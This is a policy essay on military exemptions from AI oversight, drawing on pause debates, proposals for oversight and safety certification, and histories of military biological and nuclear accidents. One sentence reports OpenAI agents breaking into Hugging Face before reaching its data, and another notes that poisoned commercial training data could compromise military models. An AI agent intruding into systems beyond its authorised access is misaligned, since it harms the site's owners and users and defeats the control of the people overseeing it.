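Some of the people most worried about catastrophe want the development of frontier models to stop, at least for a time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, thought this was far too little. His *Time* essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries."

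One of Yudkowsky's reasons for opposing a military exemption was diplomatic. If the United States stopped first, China would need to see that it was not seeking an advantage, and a secret American military project would look like an attempt to gain one. The other reason follows from his view that a sufficiently capable model would kill everyone, whether a company or an army trained it. He still gave armed forces a part in enforcement, and wanted governments to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

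In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a debate on pausing AI development. Nora Belrose (2023) argued against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, distinguishing the pause that advocates would choose from the one that governments would probably enact. She expected a real pause to leave out some countries and push research underground or towards places with looser rules. She also expected it to hinder safety research, because researchers need advanced models to experiment on.

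Belrose's distinction makes a military exemption important to consider, though she did not discuss one. Nearly every existing oversight regime exempts the armed forces, so a law pausing AI probably would too. Others in online debates about pauses have warned that such an exemption would move AI work from the civilian sector to the military. If a law stopped companies from training larger models, their researchers and chips would still exist, and the state would be the only lawful customer for that work. Development could then continue in classified laboratories, where outside safety researchers could not study the models or publish what went wrong, and an army might have the most capable model when the pause ended.

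Governments have so far mostly bought frontier models from companies, perhaps because they doubt they could keep up on their own. A pause would remove that obstacle by stopping the companies from advancing. How much of the work then moved to governments would depend on money and on whether researchers were willing to follow it, and many might not be.

The exemption would also undermine more modest plans, such as the "surgical" pause described in *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023), a summary of the debate. In this plan, the leading developers stop just before they reach dangerous AI and use their lead over China to do safety research. If the Pentagon kept going, it would use that lead to build more powerful models instead, and China would have little reason to hold back.

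Supporters of a pause have replied that a pause that exempts national security would be a failed pause, not an argument against a proper one. That is logically fair, but it does not answer Belrose, because advocates are responsible for the law they are likely to get. Neither side's reasoning supports the exemption. Yudkowsky thinks it would defeat the purpose of a moratorium, and on Belrose's reasoning it would be another way for a pause to backfire.

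Even if the exemption were deleted, the law would be hard to enforce, because an intelligence agency could secretly continue its work regardless. Inspectors would need access to military computing sites in both China and America. Matthew Barnett, another participant, argued that maintaining an indefinite pause might require increasingly draconian international pressure. Alexander thought it more likely that countries would never sign the treaty or that it would not work.

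### Civilian rules for everyone

The simplest remedy is to delete the exemptions and apply civilian rules to everybody. Besides raising objections about secrecy, expertise and constitutional authority, this would leave many of the systems that armed forces use to attack people outside the rules. American rules on frontier models apply above a threshold of computing power. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that computing power is a poor measure of military danger. They report that Ukraine is using models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than a high-end data centre chip. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Removing the federal government's exclusion from California's SB 53 would not affect systems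 of this size.

Critics propose regulating AI by its effects. Gupta and Reddie would define the weaponisation of AI by what a system can do and what its users intend, and would measure dangerous abilities with tests that are updated as the technology changes. But their definition is very broad. It covers AI used to gain an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", which includes most of what a defence ministry buys, including software that speeds the delivery of spare parts to the front. Listing high-risk uses, as the AI Act does, would be more manageable, but the Act's list contains no weapons, so the EU would have to write that part from scratch.

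Civilian rules can still help protect military AI. Khlaaf and West point out that commercial models are not properly separated from the versions that armed forces use, so someone who tampers with a commercial model's training data may be able to compromise the military system too. A civilian check on the commercial model could catch this without inspectors entering military sites, but it could not show whether the military version works.

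### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, proposes separate oversight for national security AI. Her 2025 book takes its title from what she calls the double black box. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about the book, explains that the outer box is the traditional secrecy of national security work and the inner box is an AI system whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

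Military secrecy and the opacity of AI models each block the usual way of overcoming the other. Overseers with security clearances can normally read the file on a secret operation and see why officials acted, but if software recommended the target, the file may contain only a score. Researchers outside government can learn a good deal about an opaque commercial model by testing it on thousands of inputs, but they cannot do this with a model on a classified network.

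In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) reviews the book and argues that this weakens the existing checks. Government lawyers deciding whether an operation is legal will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn why a weapon failed, how much autonomy it had or whether it contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also not want to know, because both parties see AI as the key to competing with China.

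Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law that restricts high-risk uses of AI and requires reports on them, much as presidents already report covert action. A joint congressional committee would specialise in AI. She also suggests an expert board inside the executive branch, independent but with access to classified information. Her model is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes.

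Patel's main objection is that these reporting rules are built for a limited number of separate events. A president approves a covert operation once, but software that supports a battlefield command may run around the clock and produce thousands of recommendations, more than any committee could read. It is also unclear whether legislators and their staff could evaluate the material if they got it.

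Congress could address part of this by tying reports to events it can count, such as a system's first use, a major retraining or a strike that kills civilians. The expert board could supply the technical knowledge, but Patel notes that the existing board would need a much larger mission and budget. President Trump also left that board without a quorum in January 2025 by removing three of its four members. An AI board that a president could disable in the same way would provide little oversight of that president.

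Deeks also calls for "radical transparency" about how the armed forces intend to use AI and test it. Patel doubts that secretive agencies will provide it, but she offers a useful precedent. Congress required a declassification review of important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves intelligence surveillance in closed hearings, and the redacted texts showed the public how some long-hidden programmes worked. Military AI may involve more secrets that an enemy could use immediately, but the precedent weakens the claim that agencies can publish nothing.

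The Biden memorandum required agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year, and Patel had hoped to build on it by publishing summaries of the lists. NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum eleven months after her review. Deeks had observed that only the executive has imposed substantive rules on its own national security AI, which is the best reason for the statute she prefers.

### Safety-critical engineering

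The AI Now Institute instead asks how reliable a system must be before anyone may use it. Khlaaf and West take their answer from safety engineering, which is used for aircraft controls and nuclear plants. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should estimate a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

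In this tradition, the threshold for a particular use is set first. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system meets the threshold in a defined setting. Approval covers only that setting. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. A model's score on general puzzles is therefore weak evidence that it can safely pick targets.

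Engineers often express thresholds as safety integrity levels. The failure rates below come from Khlaaf and West. The last two columns are calculated from those rates, and the final one assumes independent trials that resemble real use.

| Level | Failures allowed when the system has to act | In 10,000 such occasions | Trials without a failure needed to show it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
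| 1 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 to 10 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 at most | about 30,000 |

For example, software that had to recognise hospitals and remove them from a target list could miss up to 1,000 hospitals in 10,000 at level 1, but only one at level 4. Its makers would need about 30,000 realistic trials to prove that it met level 4, and they might have to repeat those trials after a major retraining.

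Khlaaf and West want frontier models to satisfy the kind of safety standard that other military equipment must meet. The Pentagon already has its own system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, so this proposal answers the objection that civilians do not understand weapons. They also want independent scrutiny, which they say corporate secrecy and military classification together prevent.

The main objection is that frontier models may be unable to meet the standard. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf says that the four commercial models then under Pentagon contract would probably miss the usual thresholds for critical military systems. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* lists as an open question whether anyone can validate AI to that level. If nobody can, the standard amounts to a ban on critical uses, and its supporters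 should defend it as one. Those supporters have some backing within the armed forces. Khlaaf and West quote Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, who called commercial models "not recommended for operational use cases".

Defenders of AI argue that people make mistakes too, so software should only have to beat the average person. Khlaaf and West reject this comparison because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right that an average can mislead, since one model may repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used, while analysts' mistakes vary. But they go too far in excluding human performance. If analysts wrongly identify 5 percent of targets and software wrongly identifies 2 percent under the same conditions, a fixed threshold that rules out the software could lead to more civilian deaths. A sensible standard would use both a fixed threshold and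 a comparison with human performance, and set a separate limit on the worst failure the software could cause at once.

Khlaaf and West also blame people who warn of existential risk for encouraging an arms race and replacing established safety methods with vague tests of what models can do. Earlier, in *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argued that the focus on AI-assisted biological and other weapons had drawn attention away from how armed forces already use such models for surveillance and targeting. Khlaaf still dismisses extinction scenarios, saying in September 2026 that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments" (a comment listed in the AI Now Institute's press coverage). She also said that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, well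 before they reached its data.

The charge fits AI companies that cite both extinction and China when they sell to the Pentagon, but not Yudkowsky, who wanted no exception for armed forces. Nor does it fit the Future of Life Institute, which asked NIST for limits on tolerable risk because NIST's framework let developers decide which risks were acceptable. Khlaaf and West make almost the same complaint about who sets the limits.

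The two approaches can also be used together. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw on long experience of assuring critical systems such as flight controls, and examine how those methods could support AI developers' safety frameworks. They first ask "What is the system?", which is harder to answer for a general-purpose model than for an autopilot. Failure rates from past trials are also weak evidence about a model that might behave differently in use, so critics who fear loss of control will want other tests as well.

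### Bans on particular uses

Banning a military use of AI avoids the problem of measuring the AI's reliability. Deeks would prohibit AI in nuclear command and control, the systems leaders use to order a nuclear strike. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for international limits on autonomous weapons.

The usual difficulty in restricting autonomous weapons is defining them. Missiles that follow a ship chosen by an officer have existed for decades. A missile that chooses among several ships is closer to what campaigners want to ban, but the two may differ only in software. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Patel complains that it does not explain what is appropriate or who decides. Governments are also far from agreeing on a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. The United States has opposed one, and Patel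 finds that even the countries in favour have made only vague commitments.

Patel replies that such norms take decades. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and approved the text of a binding covenant on civil and political rights 18 years later. It took another ten years for enough countries to join the covenant. This history gives campaigners a reason to be patient, but it offers little reassurance when the weapons are already in use.

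A national law could come much sooner, and it is most realistic where a country gives up little by acting alone. The United States would probably lose little security by keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches, even if Russia did not. A country that gave up autonomous drones while its enemy kept them could lose battles. Either ban would also require someone to check the software, because an observer of a drone strike cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

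## Accidents, secret tests and concealment in military biology programmes

The long record of military work on pathogens can be used to test the claim that secret programmes have serious accidents and hide them. The record contains three kinds of failing. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a leak after somebody forgets to replace a filter. A reckless decision is a deliberate choice to expose people to a danger without telling them. Concealment is hiding or falsifying the facts, whether or not anyone had already done wrong. Outside oversight affects each differently. An inspector who visits every two years will miss most accidents but would almost certainly notice an anthrax factory in the middle of a city.

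### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax, which their doctors did not at first recognise. Anthrax is a disease of livestock that people seldom catch by breathing it in. A military microbiology institute, Compound 19, lay just north of the affected area.

The anthrax leak at the Soviet institute is usually attributed to workers forgetting to replace a filter in the exhaust system, an account that Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official of the Soviet weapons programme, gave to PBS Frontline. According to the newspaper Dawn, the military did not notify the civilian authorities, and hospital officials were told only to prepare for an unspecified infectious disease. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the leak. At least 21 people had died by the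 end of that day.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Posters warned against uninspected meat, and officials burned the meat they found in vehicles entering the city from the south. Medical teams also gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics vaccinated tens of thousands of people, which was useful whatever the cause. But the last known patients fell ill in mid-May, six weeks after the leak, so an honest warning to everyone who had been downwind could have reached them in time for preventive treatment.

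The meat story lasted for 13 years, and it was good enough to impress experts. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented it in the United States, with figures of 96 cases and 64 deaths. The American scientists who met them thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence. Some of them finally reached the city in 1992, and Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, describe what they did there. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they rebuilt the list of victims from a government compensation list, gravestones, interviews with families and notes that local pathologists had made at autopsies. They then reasoned as follows:

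1. They mapped 66 patients by where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Nearly all had worked or lived in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.
2. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended classes for military reservists at a base inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April, so the exposure could not have happened earlier.
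3. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday. It seldom did so again that month.
4. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 km away.

Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, not just downwind of Compound 19. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the compound on 2 April, though they could not establish what caused the release. They documented 66 deaths. Other estimates are higher, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put the toll at about 105. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause.

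The weather records came from an archive in Colorado, but outsiders had lacked a list of who fell ill and where they had been. The Soviet authorities had that list within weeks.

If the filter story is right, the accident was a maintenance mistake that any factory could make, and an inspector might not have prevented it. A single inspection would, however, have exposed the reckless decision to handle anthrax for weapons beside a residential district. The Soviet Union had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention four years earlier, but the treaty has no inspection system.

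### The Aral smallpox outbreak

An earlier Soviet outbreak shows how concealment can leave the cause permanently in doubt. In August 1971 a young fisheries researcher fell ill around the time she returned from a research voyage to her home in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. She had smallpox, which the Soviet Union had eliminated at home decades before, and local doctors did not recognise it for nearly six weeks. Ten people caught the disease, and three of them died, a 23-year-old woman and two babies. The authorities then closed the city to most traffic, vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks and stopped the outbreak. They did not report it to the World Health Organization, although international rules required them to.

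The outside world learned of the outbreak 30 years later. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) included a translation of the secret official report and a new analysis by Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The researcher's ship had passed south of Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air. Zelicoff argued that a smallpox test there had infected her.

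He had three main pieces of evidence. The researcher told him that she never left the ship, although according to the official report she went ashore at three ports and shopped at one of them. The date the ship passed the island fits the usual delay between infection and illness. And in 2001 Pyotr Burgasov, a former chief sanitary physician of the Soviet Union, had told a Moscow newspaper that a test caused the outbreak and that the head of the KGB had ordered silence.

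Tucker and Zilinskas collected responses from several specialists. Jack Woodall, an epidemiologist, pointed out that Burgasov had helped to spread the tainted-meat story about Sverdlovsk and was wrong about some details of Aralsk. Smallpox was also spreading from Afghanistan at the time, and the ship had called at ports on dates that would fit an ordinary infection. According to the official report, a friend on board fell ill a day before the researcher. Woodall thought the evidence was insufficient to decide whether the infection came from a port or a weapons test. Serguei Popov, who had worked in the Soviet programme for 16 years, wrote that he knew the military had tested smallpox on the island. D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide campaign against smallpox, accepted that a test was possible but saw no sign of the unusually dangerous strain that Zelicoff had suggested.

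A test seems the more likely source, because two insiders have independently said that smallpox was on the island, but neither has produced a document. Woodall listed evidence that might settle the question, including the ship's log, the harbour records, the wind data and preserved tissue from the victims. Even if the virus came from Afghanistan, the government hid an outbreak of a contagious disease from its neighbours, and if a test was to blame, the military also took a reckless risk with people who had not agreed to it.

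By the late 1980s the programme behind the island employed some 60,000 people. Many worked for Biopreparat, which had about 40 sites and posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tucker and Zilinskas reviewed American intelligence assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s and found that the agencies had no firm evidence of the Soviet offensive programme, which had existed since about 1928. Western governments apparently first learned of the smallpox work from a defector in 1989. Watching from a distance was therefore a poor substitute for access to the sites, even for agencies with satellites and spies.

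However, the Soviet government also hid ordinary epidemics because they embarrassed it. The Soviet cases may therefore be better evidence about dictatorship than about armed forces, which makes the American record important.

### American tests in the open air

In September 1950 the crew of a US Navy ship spent six days spraying bacteria into the air off San Francisco to learn how badly a biological attack would affect a large city. The military took samples at 43 places and found that the bacteria had spread through the city and its suburbs, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. The officers in charge believed the bacteria were harmless, and they did not tell the residents.

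The National Research Council's *Toxicologic Assessment of the Army's Zinc Cadmium Sulfide Dispersion Tests* (1997) reports 160 tests with supposedly harmless substitutes for biological weapons, at 66 locations in the United States and Canada. Army contractors chose Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg partly because they resembled Soviet cities that the Army might attack. The contractors told city officials that they were testing smokescreens to hide cities from aircraft.

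The public did not learn of the open-air testing until 1977, according to PBS. In 1981 the family of Edward Nevin, who had died of a hospital infection after the San Francisco test, sued the government, arguing that the Navy's bacteria had killed him. They lost, partly because American law protects the government from lawsuits over many policy decisions. In 2009 the Army still blacked out parts of its 1977 history of the programme before releasing it to a member of the public who had asked for it (U.S. Army, 2009).

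It is uncertain whether the tests killed anyone. Nobody proved that the spraying caused Nevin's infection, and the National Research Council's committee found no evidence that the fluorescent powder used in other tests had made people ill at the doses involved. But doctors later recognised that the bacteria used in San Francisco can infect people who are already weak. An independent medical panel in 1950 might have asked about the risk to hospital patients. The officers had no such panel, and their cover story kept local doctors from raising the question. The spraying was a deliberate and reckless decision, which officials in a democracy concealed for 27 years.

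The Army behaved similarly after an accident with a chemical weapon. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in valleys near Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, soon after a jet sprayed nerve agent at the site. The Army at first denied running any such test, but about a week later a Utah senator's office released a Pentagon document that described it. The Army compensated the main rancher but did not accept responsibility. An Army laboratory had reported finding nerve agent in snow and grass from the area, but the public learned of the report only in 1998, from a Utah newspaper.

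In 1969, during the Cold War, Congress passed a law that gave civilians a say over particularly dangerous military experiments, partly in response to the sheep deaths. Before testing lethal chemical or biological agents in the open air, the Secretary of Defense had to notify Congress and submit the plan to the civilian health department, whose Surgeon General could recommend precautions. The military had to adopt them unless the president found that national security required otherwise.

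### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

Part of the FBI's case was a genetic link between the spores in the letters and a flask in Ivins's care. A National Academies committee that reviewed the science in 2011 found the link consistent with the FBI's account, but judged that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the FBI's circumstantial evidence, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory.

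If the FBI was right about Ivins, a trusted insider committed a crime, which is more a failure of vetting and security than an example of accident, official recklessness or concealment. A civilian laboratory could also have employed him. The case is still relevant to reporting, because in December 2001 Ivins suspected that anthrax had contaminated areas outside the sealed laboratory and cleaned them himself without reporting it. His superiors learned of this only months later, although the laboratory was by then at the centre of national attention.

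### Military laboratories under civilian inspection

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed a law in 2002 that requires laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens to register with what is now the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, runs the programme with the Department of Agriculture. The programme's inspectors can visit laboratories and suspend their registration. The law has no general exemption for the military, so Army laboratories provide rare evidence of how civilian inspection of dangerous military work turns out.

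Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, repeatedly sent other laboratories live anthrax spores that were supposed to be dead. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in a delivery. Dugway still had samples from 33 of the 86 batches it had made since 2004, and new tests found live spores in 17 of those. *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts the total at 575 live shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors.

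Nobody fell ill, and the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) judged that the shipments had not endangered the public. It treated the error mainly as an accident with scientific causes. The laboratory had tested every batch and certified it as dead, but nobody had properly validated the tests. The investigators could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments.

The investigators found that managers had responded to earlier mishaps by blaming outsiders or playing down the seriousness in reports to headquarters. Some staff had manipulated the documents that certified the anthrax spores as dead. Incidents that should have served as warnings included several between 2007 and 2011 involving anthrax, nerve agent and botulinum toxin, according to Task & Purpose's *Army's anthrax scandal due to leadership failure*. The investigators recommended that the Army consider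 holding 12 people accountable, including two former commanders of Dugway.

Inspectors had missed all this. They came only every two or three years, and Dugway's staff knew when to expect them and so could prepare and scale down dangerous work. The inspectors looked at written procedures and the state of the building but did not examine how the laboratory produced its spores.

Fort Detrick is a better example of the value of inspection. In May 2018 the steam plant that sterilised its laboratory wastewater broke down, and the laboratory adopted a different system. Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019) reported that the laboratory's registration was suspended on 18 July 2019 after CDC inspectors found faults. The new wastewater system fell below the required standard, staff had not followed local procedures, and some had missed their regular retraining.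 There had been leaks, but *Army biowarfare lab tests Ebola and plague failed safety inspection* (2019) quotes a laboratory spokeswoman as saying that they stayed inside the building. The CDC also recorded that someone had repeatedly stepped into a room without the required breathing protection while colleagues worked on an infected animal.

In this case a civilian agency found faults in a secretive military laboratory and stopped its work on restricted pathogens before anyone outside was hurt. Other projects could continue, but full operations did not resume until the spring of 2020, about eight months later. Supporters of military exemptions can fairly call that delay a drawback, since the laboratory develops vaccines and treatments for soldiers. But there is no sign that the inspection gave an enemy anything useful.

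### Comparing military and civilian laboratories

None of this proves that military laboratories are more dangerous than civilian ones, which have a poor record of their own.

The CDC, which inspects the Army's laboratories, was evidently not much more careful than the Army. In June 2014 staff at a CDC laboratory made much the same mistake as Dugway when they sent anthrax they wrongly believed dead to colleagues in less protected laboratories, exposing dozens of people to possible infection. In December a CDC laboratory made a similar mistake with Ebola, as the Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms* notes. Between those two errors, government scientists found vials of smallpox that had been forgotten for decades in a cold store at the National Institutes of Health, a case National Geographic (2016) discusses alongside Dugway's.

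Britain had a worse civilian accident in August 2007, when foot-and-mouth disease, a viral disease of livestock, appeared on farms near Pirbright in Surrey, where a government-funded institute and a private vaccine company shared a site. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through leaking drains. The occupants had known the drains were in poor condition while they argued over who should pay for repairs. The ministry that licensed the site also funded much of the institute's work, which shows that a civilian regulator can have a conflict of interest too.

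A fair comparison would need accident rates, but neither the number of accidents nor the amount of dangerous work is available. GAO counted 276 government, private and academic laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens in the United States, but the number of laboratories is a poor measure of how much work they do.

Suppose that ten of the 276 laboratories were military, and that over some period they had two serious accidents while the others had eight. The military rate per laboratory would be nearly seven times the civilian rate. If each military laboratory did five times as much dangerous work as the average civilian one, the military rate for the same amount of dangerous work would be only about a third higher. With one military accident instead of two, it would be about a third lower. Ten accidents are far too few to support a conclusion either way.

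The count of accidents is also unreliable. Before May 2015, senior Pentagon leaders did not track safety incidents at the department's biological laboratories, so they could not have known how often these occurred. Secrecy probably hides more military accidents than civilian ones. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Sverdlovsk is the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since 1975, though others almost certainly happened. But journalists pay more attention to an anthrax accident at an Army base than to one at a university. The Federal Select Agent Program reported for 2019 that most registered laboratories complied with its rules and that no reported incident had endangered the public, but its inspectors cannot assess incidents that nobody reports or discovers.

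The purpose of the work may matter more than who does it. Sverdlovsk and Vozrozhdeniye Island were part of a weapons programme, which involves outdoor tests and larger quantities of pathogens. Dugway and Fort Detrick in the 2010s did defensive research, which is closer to civilian laboratory work, and their accidents look much like civilian ones.

### Who found the faults

The difference between supervised and unsupervised laboratories is clearer in what happened after something went wrong. The table shows how long it took, after each fault was discovered, for reliable news of it to reach the public.

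| Fault | Who found it | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk anthrax release, 1979 | Staff at the institute, by Alibekov's account | 13 years |
| Pirbright virus leak, 2007 | A farmer and government vets | About a day |
| CDC anthrax error, June 2014 | CDC laboratory staff | About a week |
| Forgotten smallpox vials, July 2014 | Government scientists clearing a cold store | About a week |
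| Dugway live anthrax, 2015 | A private company that received it | Less than a week |
| Fort Detrick safety breaches, 2019 | CDC inspectors | About two weeks |

Inspectors found only one of these faults, and employees, a customer and a farmer found most of the others. This record counts against expecting periodic inspection to catch accidents in advance.

Disclosure was much faster wherever an outside body had authority, and the military laboratories were hardly slower than the civilian ones. The company that found Dugway's live spores could report them to a civilian agency, the CDC, which could order new tests, trace the shipments and suspend the laboratory without the Army's permission. Nobody in Sverdlovsk had a comparable agency to report to. Outside supervision may not be the only reason for the difference, because the United States in 2015 also had a free press and no offensive weapons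 programme to hide. But it also had a free press in 1950 and 1968, when the Army kept its city tests secret and denied the nerve agent test until a senator's office exposed it.

Better inspections might also have caught more. The Army's investigators wanted stronger joint inspections with the CDC, and their criticisms suggest that inspectors should come more often, arrive unannounced, and check the production process as well as the paperwork. Inspectors would also need to take samples and test them elsewhere, because a laboratory that had manipulated its certificates could mislead someone who only read them.

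## Nuclear weapons accidents and military programmes with good safety records

Nuclear history offers strong evidence to both sides of the debate over military exemptions. Civilian inspectors have been able to visit the US Army's pathogen laboratories since the early 2000s, but the American nuclear weapons programme had no equivalent for its first four decades, even though its accidents could have been far worse. The US Navy, however, has never needed a civilian licence for its reactors at sea, and by its own account it has run them for some seventy years without a reactor accident.

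### How the weapons complex came to regulate itself

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb programme from the Army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The commission owned the country's nuclear material and the factories that produced it. It had to meet the military's orders for bombs, but it also wrote the safety rules for the factories that made them, and nobody independent checked its work.

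The Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under an AEC licence, but the commission needed no licence for its own weapons plants. In 1974 Congress decided that one agency should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it, and moved civilian licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress did not apply this reasoning to the weapons plants, which stayed outside the new regulator's authority and passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by a department official, still quotes the law's description of the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of these sites.

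### Accidents from Bikini to Minot

The worst American nuclear weapons accident happened during a planned test. On 1 March 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific produced about 15 megatons, some two and a half times what the designers expected, because they had misjudged how part of the fuel would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died six months later. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that it had moved the islanders as a precaution and that they were well, but many went on to develop radiation burns. The miscalculation was accidental, but the decision to go ahead after forecasts of less favourable winds was closer to recklessness.

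In the 1960s the US Air Force kept B-52 bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1966 one of them collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain, and seven airmen died. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, reports that the conventional explosives in two of the four bombs went off and scattered radioactive material. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, where fire destroyed its four bombs and contaminated the ice. The Air Force ended the flights the next day.

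In September 1980 a repairman in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet and caused a fuel leak. The fuel exploded eight and a half hours later and killed one airman, but the warhead stayed intact. In August 2007 airmen at Minot in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, believing the warheads were dummies. The aircraft flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. The public found out a week later through a leak to the *Military Times*. By 2007 engineers had made warheads much less likely to explode by accident, but those changes could not prevent people from losing track of them.

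### How close the Goldsboro bomb came to exploding

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Three of the eight crew members died. The aircraft was carrying two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each, roughly 250 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. One fell freely and broke apart. The other came down by parachute almost undamaged. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a secret Sandia review from 1987 that explains what happened inside it:

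1. The twisting of the aircraft pulled out a safety pin, and a generator began to power the bomb as it fell away.
2. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened and a timer ran.
3. The bomb's low-voltage and high-voltage batteries started.
4. The impact with the ground closed a switch in the bomb, which sent the signal to fire.
5. A "ready-safe" switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and blocked the explosion.

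In a film for the laboratory's own staff, which Wellerstein also quotes, Sandia's engineers acknowledge that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that every switch but one had operated. Parker Jones, another Sandia engineer, took the more pessimistic view in a secret 1969 memo, writing that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes his judgement that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

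Once the aircraft had broken up, the bomb had only one real safeguard. The pressure switches, timer and batteries worked as they would have in a deliberate attack, because a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft moves in much the same way as one that a crew drops. The popular account, in which three of four safety devices failed, is therefore slightly misleading.

The dispute therefore depends on how reliable that switch was. The film mentions some thirty incidents in which a ready-safe switch operated by accident. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes Sandia's original investigation, which found that the impact had turned the other Goldsboro bomb's switch to "armed". The bomb still could not explode, because the shock had broken the switch's contacts and the high-voltage battery had never started. Two switches are too few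 to give a probability, but this evidence is hard to reconcile with odds anywhere near one in a million.

In 1958, however, a military briefer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in the new bombs "approaches zero", as the National Security Archive recounts. The president had every security clearance, but he depended on people who had not tested their own assumptions. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), another Sandia paper, acknowledges that engineers at the time assumed, without technical evidence, that soldered joints would open in an accident and that short circuits would disable the weapon. An overseer who can read the secret files but can't commission tests may receive the same false reassurance.

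Jones's memo became public in 2013, 52 years after the crash. Official accounts still differ on whether the conventional explosive in the second bomb went off. The Pentagon's summary reports no explosion, but the 1987 Sandia review reports one.

### One in a million per accident

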